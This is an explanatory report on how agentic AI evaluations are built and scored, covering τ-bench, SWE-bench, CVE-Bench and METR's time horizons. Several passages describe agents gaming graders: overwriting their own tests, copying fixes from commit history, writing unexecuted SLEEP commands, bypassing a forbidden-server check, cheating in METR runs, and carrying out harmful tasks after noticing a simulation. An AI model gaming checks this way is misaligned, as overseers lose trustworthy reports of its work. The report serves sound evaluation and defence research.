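# How evaluations of agentic AI systems are designed and what they are meant to reveal

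## What an agentic evaluation consists of

An agentic evaluation tests an AI agent, which is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. The agent receives a goal, a set of tools and an environment to work in, and gets a score for its actions or their outcome. The goal may be to repair software, book a flight or break into a practice computer network. AI companies run these tests while they develop a product. Government institutes and independent evaluators run them to find out what a new system can do and how it behaves.

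*Methodological Challenges in Agentic Evaluations of AI Systems* calls an evaluation agentic when its tasks are complex and the system has to interact with its environment to do them. Older question-and-answer benchmarks count how many of a model's answers match an answer key for a fixed list of questions, and a wrong answer doesn't affect the next question. In an agentic evaluation, a mistake can affect later steps. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong file has to do the rest of the task without it. For this reason, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) considers the correctness of a single output too narrow a test for agents and proposes judging whether the system behaved correctly over time.

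The more than 40 specialists at a workshop summarised in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) had no common definition of an agent. Some definitions focus on tool use, others on planning or continual learning, and the summary recommends treating agency as a matter of degree. A working description is enough for testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a 2026 guide from government bodies of nine countries and the European Union, describes an agent as a system that uses tools, runs in a loop and decides for itself how to accomplish a task.

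### One run, from instruction to score

Members of the same Network ran a joint exercise, mainly to learn how to test agents and only secondarily to rank models. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity strand used Intercode, a set of 79 hacking puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string, the "flag". Task 79 is a good example, partly because something in it was broken.

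The run begins with an instruction that told the agent to find a flag in a set format by breaking RSA, a common encryption method, three times over, using two named files. The instruction called one of them encrypt.txt, but the file was actually named encrypt.py. Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this error. When writing the instruction, the designer decides how much to tell the agent and how to word it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, recommends that the instruction make clear everything the score will depend on, and that the designer keep a reference solution to prove the task is solvable. If a strong model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, Anthropic first suspects a problem with the task rather than the model.

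The next component is the environment, which for Intercode was a container, a sealed-off virtual computer with the puzzle's files inside. The designer decides what to put there, whether to connect it to the internet, and how closely it should resemble a real system. Small faults matter a great deal. On Task 7, both agents failed all ten attempts, and according to the records, one of them tried to download a file from an address that the container could not resolve. The researchers then opened the file in an ordinary browser without trouble.

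The agent acts on the environment through tools. In this exercise, it could run commands, execute Python code, edit text and formally give up. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It passes each request to a tool, returns the result and prompts the model for its next step. The same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold, so a score measures the two together. The exercise tested two models, labelled Model E and Model F, and varied the scaffold. When the evaluators removed the Python tool, the agents mostly started Python from the command line instead, and success fell only slightly. However, token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Extra instructions to reason step by step did not improve performance.

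Models read and write in word fragments called tokens, and the token budget is the number of tokens a model may process and produce in one attempt. The exercise allowed 2.5 million. A tight budget can make a capable agent look weak, so the designer needs to know whether the limit is causing failures. On Cybench, a harder set of 40 puzzles, Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling the budget to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate. The model had been using its tokens to repeat itself without making progress. This may not hold for stronger agents, and the Network's guide refers evaluators to other cyber tests in which larger budgets did raise success.

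The transcript records everything the agent writes, every command it runs and every result. In one failed attempt at Task 79, the agent wrote that its calculation had timed out and that it was running out of ideas, then quit. A score alone would not have shown the misnamed file or that the agent was repeating itself. The researchers searched the transcripts for consecutive reasoning steps with nearly the same wording, and found them in 55% of Model E's attempts and under 4% of Model F's. Designers have to choose what to record and also who will read it, which is easier to forget.

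The grader then decides whether the run succeeded. A flag is an exact string, so a few lines of code can check it. In other tasks, the code inspects the state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Code is fast and objective but cannot judge tact or thoroughness, so designers use human graders or a second AI model with written criteria to assess those qualities. Model graders also need checking. In the fraud and leakage strand, two of them disagreed with human annotators on pass or fail in 15–36% and 23–41% of cases, depending on the language, and they usually erred on the lenient side. Some agents began to carry out a malicious request and then paused to ask for clarification. The humans failed them for partial compliance, while some of the model graders passed them because the harm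 was incomplete.

Finally, the designer turns verdicts into a score by choosing how many attempts to run per task and how to combine them. Ten attempts were more than the cyber strand needed, because the uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five and then levelled off.

### Four things a score may stand for

The most familiar target of an agentic evaluation is capability, meaning what a system can do when it tries and has suitable conditions. To measure it, evaluators need elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, scaffold and budget to get the most out of the system. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, for example, are designed to measure the most an agent can do.

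Reliability is whether the agent succeeds repeatedly under the same or slightly different conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time, which makes it capable of the task but not reliable. The Princeton researchers divide reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (how bad the failures are). They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and newer models may differ, but the result is a good reason not to infer reliability from a capability score.

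Propensity is how often a system does something when it could do otherwise. The fraud and leakage strand tried to measure this. Some of its tasks requested plainly malicious acts, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page that the agent would read during innocent work, and some were innocent but easy to handle carelessly. Averaged across nine languages, the agents behaved safely in about 46% of cases with one model and 23% with the other. These numbers are hard to interpret because the agents also failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent English tasks. If an agent does little harm only because it is too clumsy to complete a fraud, a more skilful one with the same inclinations may do a lot. The French participants therefore tried a version of the grading prompt that recorded failed tool calls separately.

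The last target of evaluation is how well an agent and a person perform together. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) distinguishes the model, the agent (model plus scaffold) and the deployed system, which also includes the operators and their organisation. Introducing an agent changes who decides what and who knows what, so a team's performance can shift while the technology stays the same, and tests of the agent alone will not detect this. Simulated users cost less than human participants but, according to Tabassi and colleagues, are a poor substitute. The direct method is a human uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with the AI system than with what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* includes advice on designing such studies.

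### Counting repeated attempts

The difference between capability and reliability shows up in two formulas. Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds in one attempt at a task, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance of success in all k attempts is

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.7 and k = 4, pass@4 is 1 − 0.3^4 = 0.992, or about 99%. For the same agent on the same task, pass^4 is 0.7^4 = 0.240, or about 24%. Both equal 70% at k = 1, and the gap between them widens as k increases. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one working solution is enough, and pass^k for agents that serve customers, who expect the agent to work every time. Pass@k also applies when an attacker can try as many times as he likes.

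In practice p is unknown, so the evaluator runs n attempts, of which c succeed, and estimates pass@k and pass^k by counting the possible groups of k attempts. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates are 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) for pass@k and C(c, k)/C(n, k) for pass^k. Seven successes in ten attempts give an estimated pass^4 of 35/210, about 17%, and a pass@4 of 100%, because only three attempts failed and any group of four must include a success. Ten attempts at one task give an imprecise estimate, so evaluators average over many tasks.

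Because of that averaging, pass@4 and pass^4 are more useful together than either is alone. If an agent always solves seven tasks in ten and never solves the other three, its average success rate, pass@4 and pass^4 are all 70%. An agent with a 70% chance on every task has the same average, but its pass@4 is 99% and its pass^4 is 24%. This difference matters to anyone deploying agents, because they can keep an agent away from a fixed set of tasks it always fails, but not from failures that could occur on any task. Real agents seem to show a mixture of both patterns. In the joint exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39.

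### Validity, and why the purpose comes first

The construct is the capability or tendency that a test is supposed to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the test measures it. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning that rests on a benchmark of maths problems. The benchmark measures accuracy at answering those problems, which may differ from mathematical reasoning. Task 79 has a cruder form of the same weakness, since its score partly reflects whether an agent looks past a wrong file name. Two narrower conditions are task validity, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability, and outcome validity, which means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. Both are relevant to τ-bench, a customer-service test that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

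External validity is whether the results hold outside the test. Making a test safer can make it less realistic. The fraud strand used only simulated tools so that no real money or data could move, but its simulated GitHub search rejected syntax that works on the real site. Some agents remarked that they were in a simulation and carried out the harmful task anyway. Their remarks are examples of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and make it unclear what the same agents would do with real accounts.

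Two official documents from 2026 start with the purpose of a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft guideline NIST AI 800-2, which NIST released for public comment in January and which covers language models and agent systems. The draft's first section covers defining objectives. The Network's members agreed on the same principle in talks that began at a 2025 meeting. They published it in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and completed their guide in July. The guide formally excludes agentic evaluations but says that many of its practices apply to them.

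The purpose comes first because, according to the Network, it shapes every later decision. An evaluator who wants the upper limit of a model's capability will tune the prompts to that model, but one who wants to know whether a particular prompt suits one model better than another has to use the same prompt for both. Forecasting everyday performance requires the scaffold and budget that users will have. A risk assessment may need the worst case, while a product comparison needs the average. An evaluator who settles the purpose only after seeing the results can choose whether to report the agent above as 99% or 24% successful. The Network's French institute goes further. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it tells evaluators to establish first which decision the test will inform, for whom, and what results would change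 the next step.

Evaluation for restriction is testing to decide whether to limit a system's release, access or permissions. Evaluators often compare the result with a threshold, a capability level set in advance at which stated restrictions or safeguards apply.

Evaluation for cooperation is meant to find what people and AI systems each lack for working well together. Evaluators look for cooperation gaps, which are shortfalls in joint performance that they can trace to the person, the AI system or the interaction between them.

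## τ-bench, a customer-service test that an agent could pass by doing nothing

τ-bench tests whether an agent can help a customer from the first message to a finished task while keeping to a company's rules. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched it in 2024, and AI developers soon began to quote τ-bench scores when they released models. The original version has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks.

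A second language model plays the customer, following a written scenario such as wanting to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent has tools that look up or change records in a database, and a policy document. The airline policy, for instance, allows compensation for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. In some tasks it also checks that the agent's messages contain required text, such as a number. This grading suits a test where every conversation is different, because the agent can ask its questions in any order and still make the right booking.

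However, the comparison cannot detect whether the agent looked anything up. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how agents' runs differed from successful reference runs. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changed the database cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing action that only gathered information. *SABER* concludes that failures come mostly from the small share of steps that change the database. That may be right, but the grading produces part of the difference, because a needless lookup doesn't change the database.

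### The agent that did nothing

Some of the simulated customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, reads the rule and declines, which leaves the database unchanged, just as it would be if the agent had never replied.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model, had scored 35% on the airline tasks. With only 50 airline tasks, a three-point gap is too small to rank the two agents, even though only the GPT-4o agent could read a ticket rule.

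Repeating the attempts does not lower the idle agent's score. It does the same thing every time, so its pass^k is 38% for any k. If an agent works on the tasks but sometimes makes mistakes, its pass^k falls as k increases, and it looks less reliable than the idle one. Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that printed the whole database in its reply. Because the grader only searched for the required text in the messages, this agent passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

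### Task validity and outcome validity

A pass is meant to show that an agent has the capability being tested. Zhu and colleagues split that inference into two conditions. The first, task validity, requires that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability. This fails when a shortcut lets an incapable agent solve the task or a faulty environment stops a capable one. The second, outcome validity, requires that the grader passes an agent if and only if it solved the task. This fails when the grader is lenient enough to pass bad work or strict enough to fail good work.

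Whether the idle agent exposes a flaw in the task or in the grading depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to leave the database in the right state, the agent has solved it, and the task takes no skill. If the task is to check the ticket and tell the customer no, the agent has failed and the grader has wrongly passed it. Zhu and colleagues present the case mainly as a failure of task validity, but in their item-by-item assessment they deduct the points under outcome validity and give τ-bench full marks for its tasks.

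A designer who blames the tasks might pair every forbidden request with a similar one that the policy allows, so that an agent that does nothing fails half the time. A designer who blames the grader would make it check that the agent read the reservation and told the customer that the request was refused. Even without either change, separate scores for forbidden and permitted requests would have shown that the idle agent passes almost none of the permitted ones.

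### The arithmetic of grader errors

Suppose an agent truly solves a share s of the tasks. The grader accepts a share a of the correct solutions and a share f of the failures. Then

observed score = s·a + (1 − s)·f

With s = 30%, a = 95% and f = 10%, correct solutions contribute 28.5 points and failures contribute 7, so the observed score is 35.5%. This is too high because the agent fails more often than it succeeds, so the grader has many more failures to wrongly accept than successes to wrongly reject. For an agent that solves 90% of the tasks, the same grader gives a score of 86.5%, which is too low. The two errors cancel out only for an agent that solves two thirds of the tasks. The grader also narrows the gap between the weak agent and the strong one from 60 points to 51.

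An evaluator who knows a and f can recover the true rate as s = (observed − f)/(a − f). In practice, people have to estimate a and f by re-grading a sample of runs, and they can easily measure the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues suggest a correction with a single error rate e, in which the expected true rate is e + (1 − 2e)p₀ and p₀ is the observed score. In their example, BIRD, a test of writing database queries, e is 11.65%, so an observed score of 30% becomes about 35%. But if the grader rejects 11.65% of correct solutions and accepts 11.65% of failures, the formula for s gives about 24%. The correction by Zhu and colleagues is right only if e is both the chance that a pass is wrong and the chance that a fail is wrong. The same error rate can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on what the re-graders counted.

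The share f also depends on the agent, so a value measured on one agent's failures may not hold for another. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, whereas one that makes wrong bookings will rarely pass by accident.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a list of checks for people who build or use benchmarks. They based the list on faults that other researchers had documented and on 17 agentic benchmarks, most of which AI companies had used to present models between January 2024 and March 2025.

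The checks on task validity cover the set-up. The designer should specify tool versions, clear out leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and freeze the environment so that it doesn't change after release. The designer should also use a reference solver to show that each task is possible, and investigate strange pilot results, such as agents failing easy tasks but passing hard ones.

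The checks for outcome validity depend on the grader. A grader that searches for text has to handle the word "not" and agents that list every possible answer. Tests of program code need to cover edge cases. A comparison of final states should allow every acceptable end state and detect damage elsewhere. If a model does the grading, there should be evidence that its grades match people's. The last group of checks covers reporting, including whether the designers publish uncertainty estimates and the scores of trivial agents.

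Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Only GAIA, a test of general assistants, came with the score of anything like a trivial agent (a search engine). Running an idle agent costs almost nothing and would have revealed τ-bench's weakness before release. The researchers measured the effect of several faults in the other benchmarks:

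| Benchmark | What the agent does | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance software jobs | The agent could overwrite the tests that graded it | 100% possible with no job done |
| KernelBench | Writes code for graphics processors | Test inputs varied in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Uses websites | Text matching ignored surplus text, and a model grader accepted some wrong or empty answers | 1.4–5.2% too high |
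| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Operates a web browser | 13 of 46 tasks broke when live websites changed | 28 points too low for one agent |

They then repaired CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit real flaws in web applications, which some of them had helped to build. In one of its attacks, the attacker sends the database a SLEEP command that runs only if a guess about the data is true, so a delay confirms the guess. The grader searched the database log for a SLEEP command, so an agent could pass by writing one anywhere in a query, even if it never ran. This raised scores by 32.5%. In another attack, the agent has to make the web application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug, and they found that an agent could contact the server itself. Success rates fell by 10% once they blocked that route. In total, Zhu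 and colleagues report that their repairs removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

### Answer keys that fail correct agents

Most of these faults made agents look better than they were, but τ-bench also had faults that made agents look worse, which the idle agent did not reveal. Cuadron and colleagues checked its tasks by hand and found many wrong answer keys. In one airline task, the key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy ruled out compensation because the customer did not want to change or cancel the reservation, so an agent that followed the policy failed. In at least three airline tasks, the key required no change where the agent should have cancelled, changed or booked a flight, so the database comparison favours an idle agent over a competent one.

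Cuadron and colleagues estimated that such errors capped scores at about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, and the grader accepted only one.

τ-bench Verified is a revised version of the test with corrected answer keys and more complete instructions. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 51.3% to 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%. GPT-5 moved from last of the three to first, so the errors had distorted both the scores and the ranking. Part of the rise probably comes from the clearer instructions, which make the tasks easier as well as fairer.

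Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of a university leaderboard for agents, warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in grading or wording. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes the leaderboard's version with only the other 26. Dropping faulty tasks is quicker than fixing them, but it makes each remaining task worth almost four percentage points of the score.

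In March 2026, Sierra revised the airline and retail tasks, along with the telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a 2025 successor in which the customer can also act on the environment. According to the company's announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, many of the fixes came from outside audits, especially by Amazon, where Cuadron and colleagues work, and several came from Anthropic. The fixes correct expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the grading criteria. The announcement gives no score for an idle agent, so it doesn't show whether an agent can still pass by doing nothing when the customer requests something forbidden.

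### Coverage and difficulty

A test with correct answer keys can still be of little use. If leading models solve nearly every task, their scores no longer separate them, and if the tasks resemble each other, a high score covers only a narrow range of work. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes three standards for tests of tool use: validity, coverage and difficulty. It defines coverage by the sequence of tools that a correct solution uses. Two differently worded requests may require the same search, check and booking.

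Keren and colleagues choose the tool calls first and then write the customer's story, whereas designers usually do the reverse. Their program samples thousands of sequences of tool calls, groups similar ones and picks a representative of each group. A language model then invents a customer, a request and database records to fit each representative. Another agent attempts the task, with partial hints, to check that it can be solved. Finally, to make the task harder, the program makes the customer vaguer and less cooperative and adds decoys, such as a fully booked flight on the desired route.

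Gemini-3-Flash solved 82–94% of the τ²-bench tasks, depending on the domain, but only 28–61% of the new ones, so its old scores did not carry over to harder requests. The new set also more than doubles the number of distinct tool combinations. The results don't show how much of the difficulty resembles real customer service, because a program chose the obstacles and language models wrote and screened the tasks. Like τ-bench, the new set measures success only by comparing final states, so an agent that does nothing would still pass any task whose solution only reads the database.

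Sierra also made the test harder by adding a banking domain in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. When the domain was released, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of its tasks. When Sierra gave the model the exact documents it needed, it still solved only 40%, which suggests that applying the rules was a bigger obstacle than finding them. *T1-Bench* (2026) instead broadens coverage, with simulated conversations across a range of service domains and tasks that combine searching, filtering, booking, changing and cancelling.

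### The audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair jobs from real software projects. The agent writes a fix for a described bug, and the project's own tests check whether it works. Some wrong fixes passed these tests, and some correct ones failed. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed about 5% of the tasks without solving the problem. In one of these tasks, a plotting function mishandled missing values. The test used data with values missing from the same rows in both columns, so it passed a fix that crashes whenever one column has more gaps than the other.

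OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the opposite error, tests that reject correct work. OpenAI, which had screened the tasks and published the set in 2024, audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had such tests. Some required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features unrelated to the bug. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, but the flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the set. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce original human fixes, a sign that the models had seen them in training. It stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified and pointed developers to SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks.

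In July 2026, less than five months after that advice, OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement because the flawed tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. Models must have passed some of these tasks, because a model that failed them all could not have scored much above 70%. They may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied the solution from the project's commit history, the stored record of past changes.

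Strict or faulty tests can also make a task seem too hard for current systems when it isn't. Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of command-line work, repaired 28 of its tasks in May. One had asked for a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but its tests expected another system's dialect. After the repairs, agents solved several tasks that none had solved before, leaving none unsolved.

### When agents look for weaknesses in the grader

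The checklist is most dependable for faults that a benchmark's design can make impossible. For example, if the answers and grading tests are on a machine the agent cannot reach, even a more capable agent cannot get them. This would have protected SWE-Lancer, and removing the commit history would have stopped the copying in SWE-bench Pro.

Other checks depend on which flaws people have found so far. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench a point for correct answer keys because its makers had described checking them by hand, but Cuadron and colleagues found errors in the keys five months later. SWE-bench Verified likewise received a point for the quality of its test cases, and full marks for task validity, before OpenAI's audit. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and that more capable agents may bring new problems.

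The arithmetic also treats f as fixed, but agents that search for weaknesses in the grader can raise it. An evaluator may re-grade ordinary failures and find that the grader accepts 10% of them. An agent that discovers a general trick can push that share to 100%, as overwriting the tests would have done in SWE-Lancer. Even without a trick, repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. If each failed attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, an agent that never solves the task still has a 65% chance of at least one pass in ten attempts.

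Evaluators therefore have reason to try to fool the grader before using it to score agents. They can run one agent that does nothing, one that prints everything it can find, and a capable one told to pass without doing the work. They also need to read transcripts of successful runs as carefully as those of failures, because a fix copied from the commit history passes the same tests as one the agent wrote itself.

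## METR's time horizon, which measures agents by the length of human work

A success rate describes how an agent did on one list of tasks. An agent that scores 80% on SWE-bench Pro may or may not cope with a job twice as large. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring agents in hours of human work instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

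### From tasks to hours

METR starts with a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, that a program can score. The tasks have to range from easy to very hard, because the method estimates the task length at which an agent goes from succeeding to failing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed a version with 228 tasks and results for 26 AI models.

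METR then times people with relevant expertise on the tasks. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts. For tasks that nobody completed, METR uses an estimate.

Agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one hour to two is the same size as the step from ten hours to twenty. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it skips some model releases because its capacity is limited.

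To get a trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line to the points. The line's slope gives the horizon's doubling time.

### The curve and the 80% horizon

Let t be the time a task takes a person, h the agent's 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve. The chance that the agent succeeds is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

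When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. With β = 0.6, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon would complete 88% of one-hour tasks, 65% of five-hour tasks and 35% of twenty-hour tasks.

Many users need an agent to succeed more often than half the time, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 and rearranging gives

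ln(0.8/0.2) = β(log2 h − log2 t80)

t80 = h · 2^(−ln 4/β)

With β = 0.6, (ln 4)/β is 2.31, and 2^2.31 is about 5. The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or two hours for this agent. People can quote either number for the same system, which accounts for some of the confusion about the chart.

The 80% figure is also less reliable than it looks. METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limits that the curve has only two parameters, so the data cannot set its top and bottom separately. An agent that gets better at very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. Suppose new successes on long tasks raise h from 10 hours to 12 and flatten the curve from β = 0.6 to 0.4. The predicted success rate on 50-hour tasks rises from 20% to about 30%, but the 80% horizon falls from two hours to just over one, even if the agent does as well on short tasks as before.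 METR calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check" and thinks a more flexible curve would be better.

The logistic curve is a choice made for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves gave nearly the same ranking of AI models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the exponential curve would put the 80% horizon of the ten-hour agent at 3.2 hours instead of two. The paper describes horizons as summaries of success on one benchmark that depend on the tasks and on the people whose times set the scale, not as fixed properties of a model.

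A ten-hour horizon refers to work that would take a human ten hours, and the agent itself may work for only minutes. The 50% success rate is an average over METR's tasks, so an employer can't hand over any ten-hour job and expect a usable result half the time. The average also doesn't show whether an agent's failures are confined to certain tasks.

### Running out of hard tasks

The horizons rose quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, METR had too few tasks that the best agents failed. The fitted curve slopes downwards only if an agent fails some tasks, and if the agent solves some of the hardest ones, a wide range of horizons fits its results.

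METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein, who insisted that the organisation's warnings about noise were serious. For the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, a comment on *how to game the metr plot* gives an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The two intervals overlap a good deal, which leaves the size of the improvement very uncertain. The overlap doesn't put the order of the models in doubt, because both faced much the same tasks and the newer one did better on them.

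In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper edge of the range. According to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, it completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours, but METR cautioned that measurements at that level were noisy.

Details of the analysis also begin to matter close to the ceiling. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

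### When the agent cheats

In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, because the result depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. An evaluator can count such a run as a success because the grader passed it, count it as a failure, or exclude it.

An invented example shows how much the way cheating is counted can change the time horizon. An agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take humans about 16 hours. It solves four honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 57% if the cheated runs are excluded and 40% if cheating counts as failure. If these attempts alone determined the position of the curve, with β = 0.6, the horizon would be 43, 22 or 10 hours, respectively.

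Counting cheating as failure gives the closest estimate of how much work a user would get from the agent. It may understate what the agent can do, because the agent might have completed the task without the shortcut. Excluding the runs with cheating assumes that the agent would have succeeded in them as often as it did in the others. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, that assumption is doubtful and the estimate is too high. The most informative remedy is to close the shortcut and run the tasks again.

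All of this depends on reviewers noticing the cheating. The transcript of a task that would take a person several days can be too long for anyone to read closely, and every cheated run that reviewers miss counts as a success. In the example, missing one of the three cheated runs raises the strictest estimate from 10 hours to 16. As tasks get longer, the horizon depends more on how well evaluators can search transcripts, so they need to report how they searched whenever they publish a value.

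### The update of November 2026

METR published a new version of the measure on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence about public models' ability to speed up AI research and development. The update adds tasks far longer than those in the original set, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review.

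*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand, citing The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports, from the same source, that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply it by ten in a year. In January, METR (2026) found that a doubling time of 196 days fitted the whole period since 2019, which is a little over threefold growth a year.

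The lengths of the new tasks are estimates. Timing people on all of them would be very expensive. To have five experts attempt each of twenty week-long tasks, METR would have to pay for 4,000 hours of work, about two years of one person's time, and some attempts would fail. Kinniment and colleagues discuss difficulty estimation and human baselines in a separate appendix. Using estimates doesn't change how the curve is fitted, but any consistent error in them carries over to the horizon. If people would need half the estimated time, the true horizon is half the published one. A week-long horizon therefore has weaker support than the 40 minutes METR reported for o1, although the larger task set provides more failures for fitting the curve.

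METR also included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. These tasks address a gap in the original set. Developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models on any task where a program can check the answer. The tasks that are easiest to put into a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train on, and models may improve faster on them than on other tasks.

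Press accounts of the evaluation designs are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The bar may be lower than real usefulness, or the accounts may refer to different groups of models. Either way, models improved over the year, but METR had not yet received a design it wanted to use.

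Results of this kind are hard to convert into a time horizon. A person has to read each design, people will disagree about borderline ones, and there may be no natural line between success and failure. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tasks, said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

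### Whose hours?

METR measures the length of a task by how long particular people take to do it, and critics have questioned the choice of people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample drawn from its researchers' own peers. If these people are faster or slower than the professionals a reader has in mind, the horizon is wrong by the same factor.

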